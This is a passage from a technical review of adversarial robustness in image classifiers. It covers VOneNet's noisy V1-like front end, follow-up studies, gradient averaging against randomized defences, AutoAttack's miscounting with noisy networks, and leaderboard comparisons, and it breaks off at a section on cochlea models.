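Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with an ordinary ResNet50 and two versions that other groups had trained to be robust. One was trained adversarially with an L∞ limit of 4/255. The other was trained on images with added noise, chosen to cause as many errors as possible, and on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly.

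| Network | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50 trained on image noise and repainted images | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The V1 front end tripled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.9 percentage points. Adversarial training gave slightly higher accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on unaltered images and 6.5 on corrupted ones. A VOneNet also trains in the ordinary way, without the extra computation that adversarial training requires. The front end also improved two other classifiers, the older AlexNet and the brain-inspired CORnet-S.

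VOneResNet50 does not come first in any of the three columns. Dapello and colleagues base their claim that it beats the other defences on averages across the columns, which give each kind of test equal weight. The network trained on image noise would be the best choice for someone concerned only with fog and blur.

The white-box figure is an average over six attacks, two strengths in each of the three norms, so it doesn't show how steeply accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger. VOneResNet50 classified 61.9% of images correctly at the weaker L∞ limit of 1/1020 but only 30.3% at 1/255, where ResNet50 scored below 1%. All six attacks are weak by the standards of later work. When Dapello and colleagues raised the L∞ limit to 4/255, VOneResNet50's accuracy fell nearly to chance.

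### Removing one part at a time

To find out where the robustness came from, Dapello and colleagues trained six more versions of VOneResNet50, each with one part of the V1 model removed or altered. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete network.

| Change to the V1 model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
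| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No filters for broad stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Noise contributes far more to VOneResNet50's robustness under attack than its other components do. Without noise, the model classifies 20.5% of attacked images correctly, so the filters and cell types add only about 4 points to ResNet50's 16.4%. That gain disappears under a stronger attack with an L∞ limit of 1/255, where the noise-free version scores about 1%, much like ResNet50. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and found that the filters alone gave no meaningful robustness, while the complete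 front end gave a little.

On common corruptions, the improvement comes from the filters. The noise-free version averages 41.5% accuracy, 2.7 points above ResNet50, and adding noise removes more than half of that gain. The loss is concentrated in fog and reduced contrast. On foggy images, VOneResNet50 scored 30.1% with noise and about 42% without it, compared with 43.6% for ResNet50. On images with reduced contrast, the noise lowers accuracy by 10 points. Both corruptions weaken the differences between light and dark that Gabor filters detect. When a unit's variance equals its activity, a weaker response also has a lower signal-to-noise ratio, which probably explains the loss. Noise improves accuracy by 4 to 6 points on some other corruptions, including pixelation and the distortion of frosted glass.

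Dapello and colleagues varied the number of filters between 64 and 1,024. More filters improved accuracy on unaltered and corrupted images, but networks with 64 or 128 filters were the most robust to attacks. The standard front end has about 1.6 million units (512 × 56 × 56), each with independent noise. Adding filters gives the later layers more noisy copies of similar information to average over, which would explain both results.

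### Noise in an ordinary first layer

To test whether noise is enough without the V1 filters, Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise, again scaled to match the activity of V1 neurons, to the output of ResNet50's ordinary first layers. VOneResNet50 scores 18 points higher than ResNet50 on the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images. The V1 filters alone add 3.4 points, and noise alone adds less than half of the gain, or under 9 points. The remaining gain, at least 5.6 points, requires both.

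Dapello and colleagues concluded that noise and V1-like features reinforce each other. But the V1 filters are also fixed, unlike ResNet50's first layers. A first layer that continues to learn can increase its activity relative to the noise, unless the scaling to V1 activity adjusts to match. Part of the extra benefit could therefore come from preventing this increase, and fixed filters of another kind might work equally well.

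Su and Kempe replaced the V1 model with fixed wavelet filters, which come from mathematics and signal processing rather than recordings from neurons. With simple Gaussian noise added after the filters, the network was more robust than the one with the V1 front end. Without noise, it had almost no robustness to gradient-based attacks. So noise seems to improve robustness only when it follows suitable fixed filters, but those filters need not copy V1.

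### Switching the noise off after training

VOneResNet50 had its noise on while under attack, so these results don't show that noise changes what a network learns. To test this, Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise in the trained network, attacked the network again, and left the noise off while checking whether each attack had succeeded.

More than half of the 34.7-point improvement over ResNet50 remained, so the network must still have classified over 33% of the attacked images correctly. The version trained without noise classified 20.5% correctly.

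These two networks have the same structure, learned from the same photographs, and have V1 filters drawn from the same distributions. The difference is that one was trained with noise. Both are attacked with the noise off, so the gap between them cannot come from blurred perturbations or random gradients. Training cannot alter the V1 filters, so the effect of the noise must lie in the weights of the later layers. This experiment is therefore the main evidence for the learning claim.

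Somewhat more than half of the improvement remains when the noise is off during the attack, but this is limited evidence about what the later layers learned. They might have switched to sturdier features, or kept much the same features and responded to them less steeply. Bishop's penalty would encourage both changes, and they can't be distinguished by measuring robust accuracy. Gradients can also be uninformative in a network without noise, although a second type of white-box attack gave nearly the same results. The rest of the improvement depends on having the noise on during the attack. It could be real protection or a sign that the attacker had not averaged over enough passes.

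Like the network with noisy model neurons, the network trained on image noise had noise in training and none when tested, yet its accuracy under attack was 17.3%, hardly better than ResNet50's 16.4%. Noise in training is therefore not enough by itself to produce robust later layers. The comparison does not show which difference mattered, because the two noise-trained networks also had different first layers and training images, and their noise differed in size and pattern as well as location.

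### More noise, less noise and no noise

Dapello and colleagues varied the relative size of the noise only by changing the time window or removing the noise altogether. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (2021), Baidya, Dapello and colleagues compared full noise, noise with half the standard deviation and no noise. They used a smaller classifier, ResNet18, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. They tested corruptions but not attacks. In the table, pixel noise is the average of three corruptions that add random noise to the image.

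| Front end | Unaltered images | Pixel noise | Fog | Low contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet18) | 58.9% | 21.6% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 23.2% |
| V1 model, no noise | 56.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| V1 model, half noise | 54.4% | 28.1% | 20.1% | 7.7% | 25.1% |
| V1 model, full noise | 52.3% | 29.3% | 17.7% | 6.2% | 24.5% |

Each increase in internal noise improved accuracy on images with pixel noise and reduced it on foggy, low-contrast and unaltered images. Average accuracy over all corruptions barely changed because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The losses on fog and low contrast also appeared on ImageNet, but the gain on pixel noise did not. Removing the internal noise on ImageNet raised accuracy on images with pixel noise by about 2 points, which was within the variation between training runs. Internal noise therefore does not reliably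 protect a network even against random noise in its input.

Baidya and colleagues also found that noise can stop a network from learning something useful. They averaged the outputs of eight networks with different V1 models, which raised accuracy on corrupted images to 31.0%. They then trained single networks to imitate the averaged outputs, a technique called distillation. A network with a noise-free V1 model improved from 24.1% to 26.3% on corrupted images and from 56.0% to 57.8% on unaltered ones. A network with full noise improved only from 24.5% to 25.0% on corrupted images and did slightly worse on unaltered ones. Evidently, noise can hide useful detail as well as make brittle features unreliable.

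### Matching V1's filters without the noise

Several later studies with V1 front ends left out the noise, so their gains come from filters and other fixed processing. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether it matters that the filters follow the distributions measured in monkeys. They removed the noise from the V1 front end and trained two versions on Tiny ImageNet. For one, they sampled the filter properties from the measured distributions. For the other, they sampled each property uniformly and independently from the same range.

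The version with measured distributions was 7.85% more accurate, in relative terms, than ordinary ResNet18 on corrupted images. The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate than the measured version and did worse on all 15 corruptions. Barbulescu and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. In the original ImageNet experiment, the same change to uniform distributions had no clear effect on accuracy under attack.

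Barbulescu and colleagues also looked for the cause. In both versions, the later layers gave similar weights to filters with similar properties, but the versions had different numbers of each type of filter. To estimate each type's influence, they multiplied the number of filters by their average response and the average size of the weights applied to it. Filters for very fine stripes had a disproportionate influence in the uniform version, while most of the influence in the other version came from filters for medium to fine stripes.

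The experiment compared only two distributions, so it does not justify the word "necessary" in the paper's title. Other sets of filters might do as well as V1's. The study does show that a V1 front end without noise can substantially improve robustness to corruptions.

### Adding the retina and the thalamus

Visual signals pass through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the thalamus, before they reach V1. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added a model of these earlier stages. It first adjusts each part of the image to the local brightness. It then applies filters that subtract the average over a wide area from the average over a small area at its centre, so they respond to spots and edges rather than uniform areas. One of its two pathways also divides each response by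 the local contrast, so that responses vary less between faint and strong patterns.

These networks had no noise either, because Piper and colleagues removed it from the V1 model and left adding noise at each stage to future work. On Tiny ImageNet, the V1 model alone improved ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3% in relative terms, the retina and thalamus model alone by 12.7%, and the two together by 18.1%. The combined model improved accuracy in every category of corruption, including weather. The study did not test robustness to adversarial attacks, the kind of robustness that noise had most affected in 2020.

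In 2025, the same three researchers restored the noise in a revised model and tested it on ImageNet. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) added noise to both the retina and thalamus stage and the V1 stage. Because neurons before V1 are more reliable than those in V1, with a variance below their average response, the researchers set the noise so that the variance was about equal to the average only at the output of V1. They scaled responses to spike counts over 50 milliseconds instead of 25. The table shows the accuracy of the combined network, EVResNet50, under the same six attack settings as in 2020, along with the accuracy of two of the versions from which they removed a part.

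| Network | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 39.1% | 75.4% |
| VOneResNet50 (V1 stage only) | 50.5% | 40.4% | 72.9% |
| EVResNet50 (both stages) | 53.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| EVResNet50 without noise in the retina and thalamus stage | 48.5% | 41.9% | 72.6% |
| EVResNet50 without the V1 stage | 51.8% | 42.7% | 71.6% |

The first two rows closely reproduce the 2020 results, with a slightly different V1 model and a different noise scale. The replication is not fully independent, because Marques co-led the original study.

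The fourth row separates the contribution of the early noise from that of the new filters. Piper and colleagues removed the noise from the retina and thalamus stage and increased it in the V1 stage, keeping the total variability at V1's output roughly the same. Accuracy under attack fell by 5.3 points, to slightly below that of VOneResNet50, so the extra robustness to attacks came from adding noise earlier, not from the new filters. Accuracy on corrupted images did not change, so the improvement there came from the filters and the adjustments for brightness and contrast.

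Early noise may be more effective because it passes through the V1 filters. Many of those filters overlap and receive the same noisy signals, so their outputs share some of the noise, which makes it harder to average away.

The last row weakens the case for copying V1 in particular. A front end that stops at the thalamus, without the original study's Gabor filters or complex cells, did slightly better than VOneResNet50 on attacks and corruptions. It still has fixed filters followed by noise, like Su and Kempe's wavelet network. Every version of EVResNet50 included some noise, so the 2020 experiment remains the better guide to how much noise contributes in total.

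As in the earlier studies, noisy front ends reduced accuracy on images with snow, frost, fog or altered brightness. ResNet50 scored 36.1%, VOneResNet50 32.6% and EVResNet50 30.6%. Removing the early noise recovered 1.6 points. The noise-free networks of 2024 had improved in this category, although on smaller images and with a somewhat different retina model.

Piper and colleagues also combined their front ends with PRIME, a method that trains networks on randomly distorted images. They tested these networks on a wider set of twelve attacks, including much stronger ones, so the accuracies under attack are lower. With PRIME alone, ResNet50 classified 52.6% of corrupted images and 14.3% of attacked images correctly. Adding the full noisy front end barely changed accuracy on corrupted images, at 53.2%, but raised accuracy on attacked images to 30.7%. Ordinary training methods can therefore provide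 most of the front end's benefit on corrupted images, but the front end still helps against attacks.

In more recent work, Preble and colleagues add noise deeper in the network, at an inner layer of a trained classifier. They freeze the weights up to that point and retrain only the layers that follow, so the network again cannot reduce the noise's relative effect by amplifying the signal.

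## Tests with stronger attacks

Noise can make a network look harder to fool than it is, because it randomizes the gradients that a white-box attacker follows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that gradient masking can make an attack fail without reducing the number of perturbations that would fool the network.

### Averaging random gradients

Suppose the gradient for a pixel varies from pass to pass, with a standard deviation ten times the size of its average. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient. If the variation is Gaussian, a single pass gives the right sign with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%, barely better than chance. If every pixel were like this one, the pixels that moved the wrong way would cancel most of the benefit from those that moved the right way, and a small step would raise the loss by only about 8% as much as a step based on the average gradient.

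The network will draw fresh noise when it classifies the altered image, so the attacker needs a perturbation that raises the loss on average over the noise η. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓE[L(x, η)] = E[∇ₓL(x, η)] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(x, ηⱼ).

The attacker can therefore run k passes with independent noise and average the results, which divides the standard deviation by √k. In the example, the average of ten passes has the right sign 62% of the time, and the attack achieves a quarter of the full increase in loss. With a hundred passes, the sign is right 84% of the time and the attack achieves 68% of the full increase. Taking many small steps also helps, because the errors of different steps partly cancel.

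In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used gradient averaging against randomized defences. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Stochastic activation pruning is the closest of these methods to internal noise. It randomly silences units in every layer, and units with weak responses are the most likely to be silenced. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with many steps, averaged ten gradients at each step, and corrected a numerical fault in the gradient calculation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an L∞ limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

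Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and added a border of random width. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered it computationally impossible for an attack to cover more of the random choices. Gradient averaging reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials. By contrast, Athalye and colleagues could not overturn Mądry and colleagues' results for adversarial training.

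They also listed five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than one with gradients.
- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not increase the damage.

### How VOneResNet50 was checked

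Dapello and colleagues followed this advice when they attacked VOneResNet50, averaging ten gradients at each of 64 steps. Using ten gradients instead of one lowered average accuracy over their six attacks only from 52.8% to 51.1%. The effect was larger for the strongest L∞ attack, with a limit of 1/255, where accuracy fell from 36.4% to 30.3%. Larger limits lowered accuracy further, eventually to 0%, and attacks with many steps lowered it more than attacks with one.

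They then tried to improve the 1/255 attack on 500 images. With the best step size and 128 gradients per step, VOneResNet50's accuracy fell to 26.0%. Using 1,000 steps lowered it by only another half a percentage point, and restarting the attack from several random points did not lower it further. Ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8% under the same limit. Testing with only a naive attack would have overstated VOneResNet50's accuracy by roughly ten points, but most of its advantage over ResNet50 remained under the stronger attack.

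These checks rule out the crudest kind of gradient masking. They do not cover the two signs on the list that require gradient-free attacks. A different type of gradient-based attack gave similar results with the noise off, but that test is not conclusive because a front end can mask gradients without noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a trained, noise-free front end that lost only a few percentage points of accuracy to a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts. An attack designed to get around the masking succeeded against them nearly 100% of the time.

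### The V1 front end at standard attack strength

Researchers usually test defences at an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, well above the limits in the VOneNet study. Su and Kempe therefore tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD and averaging ten gradients at each step. They compared it with adversarial training and with their wavelet front end, whose Gaussian noise has a constant size. The table also gives results for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

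| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 filters, brain-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.10 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.20 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

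Three of these networks are the fairest to compare because they have similar accuracy on unaltered images, between 56% and 59%. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network scored 31.5%, the wavelet network 20.7% and the V1 network 9.5%. Adding more noise to the wavelet network raised its accuracy under attack by only about four percentage points and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by ten or more.

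Even 9.5% may overstate the V1 network's robustness, because some of its correct answers may be due to chance. A deterministic network can score 0% under attack, but one that guessed at random among ten classes would score 10% whatever the attacker did.

The disagreement with the original study is smaller than it looks, because the attacks were so different. A limit of 8/255 is eight times the strongest L∞ limit in the main VOneNet tests and 32 times the weakest. At 4/255, the usual limit on ImageNet, VOneResNet50 was already close to chance. Dapello and colleagues estimate that the front end lets ResNet50 withstand perturbations about four times as large before its accuracy drops to a given level. The gain is real, but ResNet50 fails at such small perturbations that four times their size is still below the usual limit. The stronger attack matters more for building a secure classifier, but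 the weak attacks can still show whether noise changes a network's sensitivity at all.

Su and Kempe's test may also put the V1 model at a disadvantage. Its filters were designed for photographs 224 pixels wide, and a filter of the original 25 pixels would cover most of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image. The rest of the network was small, with two convolutional layers after the front end and one final layer. Adversarial training reached only 31.5% in a network of this size, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a larger one. The results therefore compare the methods in one small network and do not show the best any of them can do.

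The wavelet front end's advantage may come partly from its smaller output. It produces about 15,600 values (243 × 8 × 8), while the V1 model produces about 524,000 (512 × 32 × 32). The later layers of the V1 network can therefore average over about 34 times as many noisy values, and averaging lets a network keep using brittle features.

Su and Kempe also tried brain-like noise after fixed filters with random weights, which gave an accuracy of 0.07% under PGD. Constant Gaussian noise after the V1 filters did no better. They concluded that the V1 front end works only as a whole. But they did not match the strength of the noise across these tests, and it may have been too weak to matter in the random-filter and constant-noise networks. Brain-like noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.7 points in the V1 network, but by only 0.4 points in the random-filter network. Even the strongest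 constant noise they tried on the V1 filters lowered it by only 1.4 points.

### Why AutoAttack misjudges noisy networks

AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the last searches at random without gradients. It needs no tuning, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack should do at least as much damage as plain PGD, and it did against Su and Kempe's adversarially trained network, but it did less than PGD against every noisy network in their study. The V1 network scored 27.6% under AutoAttack, which would put it slightly ahead of adversarial training, but only 9.5% under PGD.

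A weak attack overstates robustness, so the lower score is more credible. Su and Kempe had used AutoAttack's version for randomized networks, which averages 20 gradients at each step. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, had declared it suitable for such networks.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, traced a similar discrepancy to AutoAttack's code. The program counts an image as adversarial as soon as the network misclassifies it once. One error is enough for a deterministic network, which will repeat it, but a noisy network may make an error by chance, even on an unaltered image. If it classifies an image correctly on 60% of passes, the first pass has a 40% chance of producing an error, which makes AutoAttack stop working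 on that image. With fresh noise, the network will still classify the same image correctly 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues changed the program to test each candidate image 20 times and keep the image that causes the most errors. Accuracy under L∞ attacks fell by 6 to 11 points for three defences, to about the level that PGD with gradient averaging had reached. The same flaw probably explains the scores in Su and Kempe's study, though the gaps there are larger, at 10 to 19 points.

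### Random transformations

Averaging gradients does not guarantee a strong attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) re-examined defences that apply a random series of changes to an image, such as blurring, cropping or added noise, and average the network's answers over several altered copies. The best-known, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), had a reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

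Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so its designers attacked it using the gradients of small networks trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on ten ImageNet classes with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Its accuracy was 52% under an attack based on the imitations and 25% under one that used exact gradients wherever they existed.

They then built the strongest version of the defence they could, with an automated search for the best settings of 33 transformations, and designed an attack for it. The attack has three main parts:

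1. It averages the network's raw class scores over the random copies before computing the loss. The loss is the highest score for any wrong class minus the score for the correct class.
2. It reduces the weight of gradients that pass through the network's more complicated internal paths, because these vary more between copies.
3. It uses momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to later steps and so averages gradients over time.

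The defence classified 89% of unaltered images correctly. Ordinary gradient averaging reduced its accuracy to 71%, and AutoAttack with gradient averaging reduced it to 85%. The new attack reduced it to 6%, but only to 51% without momentum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the new attack reduced accuracy to 29.9%, slightly below the 33.8% under ordinary gradient averaging. Two adversarially trained networks scored 45% and 47%.

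Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacks with the least variable gradients did the most damage. Standard theory gives one reason. For a simple, bowl-shaped loss, the error remaining after T steps is at most of the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures how much the gradient estimates vary. Halving the second term takes four times as many steps. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack was still improving after 1,000 steps. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) also combined gradient averaging with momentum, and its attack did more damage to BaRT and another randomized defence than AutoAttack's version of PGD did.

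These results leave some doubt about VOneResNet50, because Dapello and colleagues used plain PGD with gradient averaging, the kind of attack that left BaRT with 71% accuracy when a better one left it with 6%. But cropping or recolouring an image, as BaRT does, can change the gradients far more than adding noise to the units of one layer, as VOneResNet50 does. VOneResNet50's accuracy had also nearly stopped falling with 128 gradients per step. A stronger attack would probably lower its accuracy further, but a drop as large as BaRT's seems less likely.

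### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a biologically motivated defence that appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks. The defence drew on the small, involuntary eye movements that keep shifting the image on the retina. Its network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels. Each copy has a small shift, slight changes in contrast and colour, and its own random noise, which is added to the image rather than inside the network.

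The network also makes a separate prediction from each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when a perturbation makes the final layers classify a picture of a dog as a car, the middle layers usually still classify it as a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

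Without adversarial training, the best version scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best published results at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from adversarial training. Attacks on the network also changed images in ways people could interpret, such as adding cat-like features when the target was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign that the network relied on features more like those people use.

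In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a single network trained with the published code, without the further ensembling used to get the highest scores. Its loss surface around an image was full of spikes, and became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed. They also checked the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, and the attack found it in only 60% of cases.

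They then made the attack stronger in stages, using 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaging added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, different step counts and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
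| Best result from two separately developed attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell most when the attack bypassed CrossMax, so noise was only part of what had weakened the earlier attacks. Averaging gradients as well lowered accuracy by another five points, and later refinements used up to 100 gradients per step.

An early version of the evaluation reported results from perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit, because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

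The defence's gradients looked meaningful to people, as did some of the successful perturbations. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but that a network with interpretable gradients is not necessarily robust. They added that arguments from the human visual system can suggest a defence but are not evidence that it works.

### Does the randomness itself protect?

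If a noisy network resists a strong attack, its robustness could come from the unpredictability of the noise or from the rest of the system. Fixing the noise can distinguish these explanations, because the attacker then knows exactly what the network will compute.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the noise in three randomized defences on CIFAR-10. Randomized smoothing was just as robust to PGD when it used the same noise every time, as long as it voted over at least about five noisy copies. A defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model kept almost all of its robustness. The robustness of DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification, fell from 88% to 67%. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the robustness came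 from voting and denoising, not from randomness.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about defences like DiffPure. When the attacker knew every random draw, the two versions they tested lost most of their robustness. Their result is probably more reliable because their attacks were probably stronger: they computed exact gradients through the whole denoising process and reduced the original, random DiffPure to 56%. It suggests that the denoiser removes adversarial perturbations poorly and that the attacker is mainly hampered by not knowing the upcoming noise. VOneResNet50, by contrast, kept more than half of its improvement with the noise off.

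Unpredictability also helps an attacker who can try again. If a noisy network classifies an altered image correctly with probability p, it will do so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, the chance of surviving 20 attempts is 36%. A deterministic network gives the same output every time, so repeating the attempt does not help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues confirmed that randomized smoothing becomes less robust than its fixed-noise version as the number of attempts grows. The problem should be worse for stochastic front ends, which use one noisy pass instead of a vote. Their reported accuracies under attack are averages over single attempts, so they do not reflect this weakness.

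### Noise-based defences and the leaderboards

The main leaderboard for adversarial robustness, *RobustBench*, does not rank noisy networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) admitted only classifiers that give the same output every time for a given input, because noise makes standard attacks much less effective and gradient averaging does not always correct for it. They said they would relax the rule if a reliable standard test became available. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks defences against several kinds of attack, has the same restriction. Liu and colleagues' corrected AutoAttack could be a step towards a standard test for noisy networks, but on one defence it took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD with gradient averaging.

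These leaderboards therefore do not rank noise-based defences against adversarial training. The closest substitute is to compare results from separate studies that used CIFAR-10 and an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives the lowest accuracy reported for each defence in the study named.

| Defence | Study | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end, small network | Su and Kempe | 58.7% | 9.5% |
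| Noisy copies at several resolutions | Zhang and colleagues | 88.9% | 10.9% |
| Wavelets and Gaussian noise, small network | Su and Kempe | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training, small network | Su and Kempe | 58.1% | 26.2% |
| Random transformations | Sitawarin and colleagues | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | Sitawarin and colleagues | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' method | Sitawarin and colleagues | 81.9% | 45.3% |
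| DiffPure | Liu and colleagues | 89.3% | 56.0% |
| Best RobustBench entry in August 2024, adversarial training | Fort and Lakshminarayanan | not given | 73.7% |

The networks differ in size and training data, and the attacks differ in strength, so small gaps between scores mean little. For example, the wavelet network's 24.8% comes from a PGD attack, while the 26.2% for adversarial training in the same small network comes from AutoAttack. Adversarial training scored 31.5% under the same PGD attack.

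DiffPure is the only noise-based defence in the table to beat an adversarially trained network of ordinary size, and it is still almost 18 points behind the leader. Like the 2022 denoising method for randomized smoothing, it relies on an ordinary classifier, so its success provides little evidence for the learning claim.

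## Experiments that change the kind and the place of the noise

The VOneNet experiments used one kind of noise, independent in each unit, and added it in one place, after a fixed model of V1. Later experiments varied the amount of noise, its pattern across units and its position, and tested it in networks that process speech or communicate by spikes. Some also examined how noise changes the responses inside a network.

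### The geometry of noisy responses

Adversarial training and a noisy front end both make ResNet50 more robust, but perhaps in different ways. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues compared them by treating the activity of a layer's N units as a point in N-dimensional space. An ordinary network maps an image to a single point, while a noisy network produces a cloud, with one point for each presentation of the image. Perturbing an image in many ways also produces a cloud, as does showing many images of the same class.

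The width of a cloud is R√D, where R is its radius and D is roughly the number of dimensions it spreads across. If each cloud receives one of two labels at random, capacity is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can usually separate by label, divided by the number of units, N. Single points have a capacity of 2, so with 1,000 units a boundary can separate about 2,000 of them. Wider clouds have a lower capacity because fitting a boundary between them is harder.

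For unperturbed images, VOneResNet50's capacity rose from 0.13 immediately after the noise to 0.91 in the last layer before classification, or from about 130 to 910 images per 1,000 units. The later layers therefore undo much of the spreading that the noise causes.

The researchers then perturbed each of 100 ImageNet photographs in 50 ways, within an L∞ limit of 8/255. In the adversarially trained network, the cloud of responses to each photograph stayed about equally wide from layer to layer. The cloud grew in the noisy network, VOneResNet50, as it did in ordinary ResNet50. Adversarial training therefore keeps the effect of a small change from growing through the layers, which the noise in VOneResNet50 does not do.

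VOneResNet50's protection can be seen by comparing its responses to perturbed images with its noisy responses to the originals. For attacks too weak to reduce its accuracy much, the two sets of response clouds had about the same capacity, so the perturbations added little to the spread that the noise had already caused. To check that the clouds also lay in the same place, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart, using activity recorded just after the noise was added. The weaker the attack, the more errors the classifier made.

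This protection is limited because noise can hide only small shifts in activity. Suppose a perturbation shifts the average activity by a distance Δ, and each unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Given one noisy response, the best possible classifier can tell whether the image was perturbed with probability Φ(Δ/2σ). That is 69% when Δ equals σ, but 98% when Δ is four times σ. This fits the collapse of VOneResNet50's accuracy under stronger attacks. The test with the linear classifier may exaggerate the overlap, because a classifier with 5,000 inputs and only a few thousand examples can miss a small difference.

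This geometry comes from the noise, not the V1 filters. A ResNet50 with noise after its ordinary first layers showed the same pattern as VOneResNet50, while a VOneResNet50 without noise resembled the undefended network. But noise after ordinary first layers provides less than half of the V1 front end's benefit, so overlapping clouds do not guarantee much robustness.

### Noise after a model cochlea

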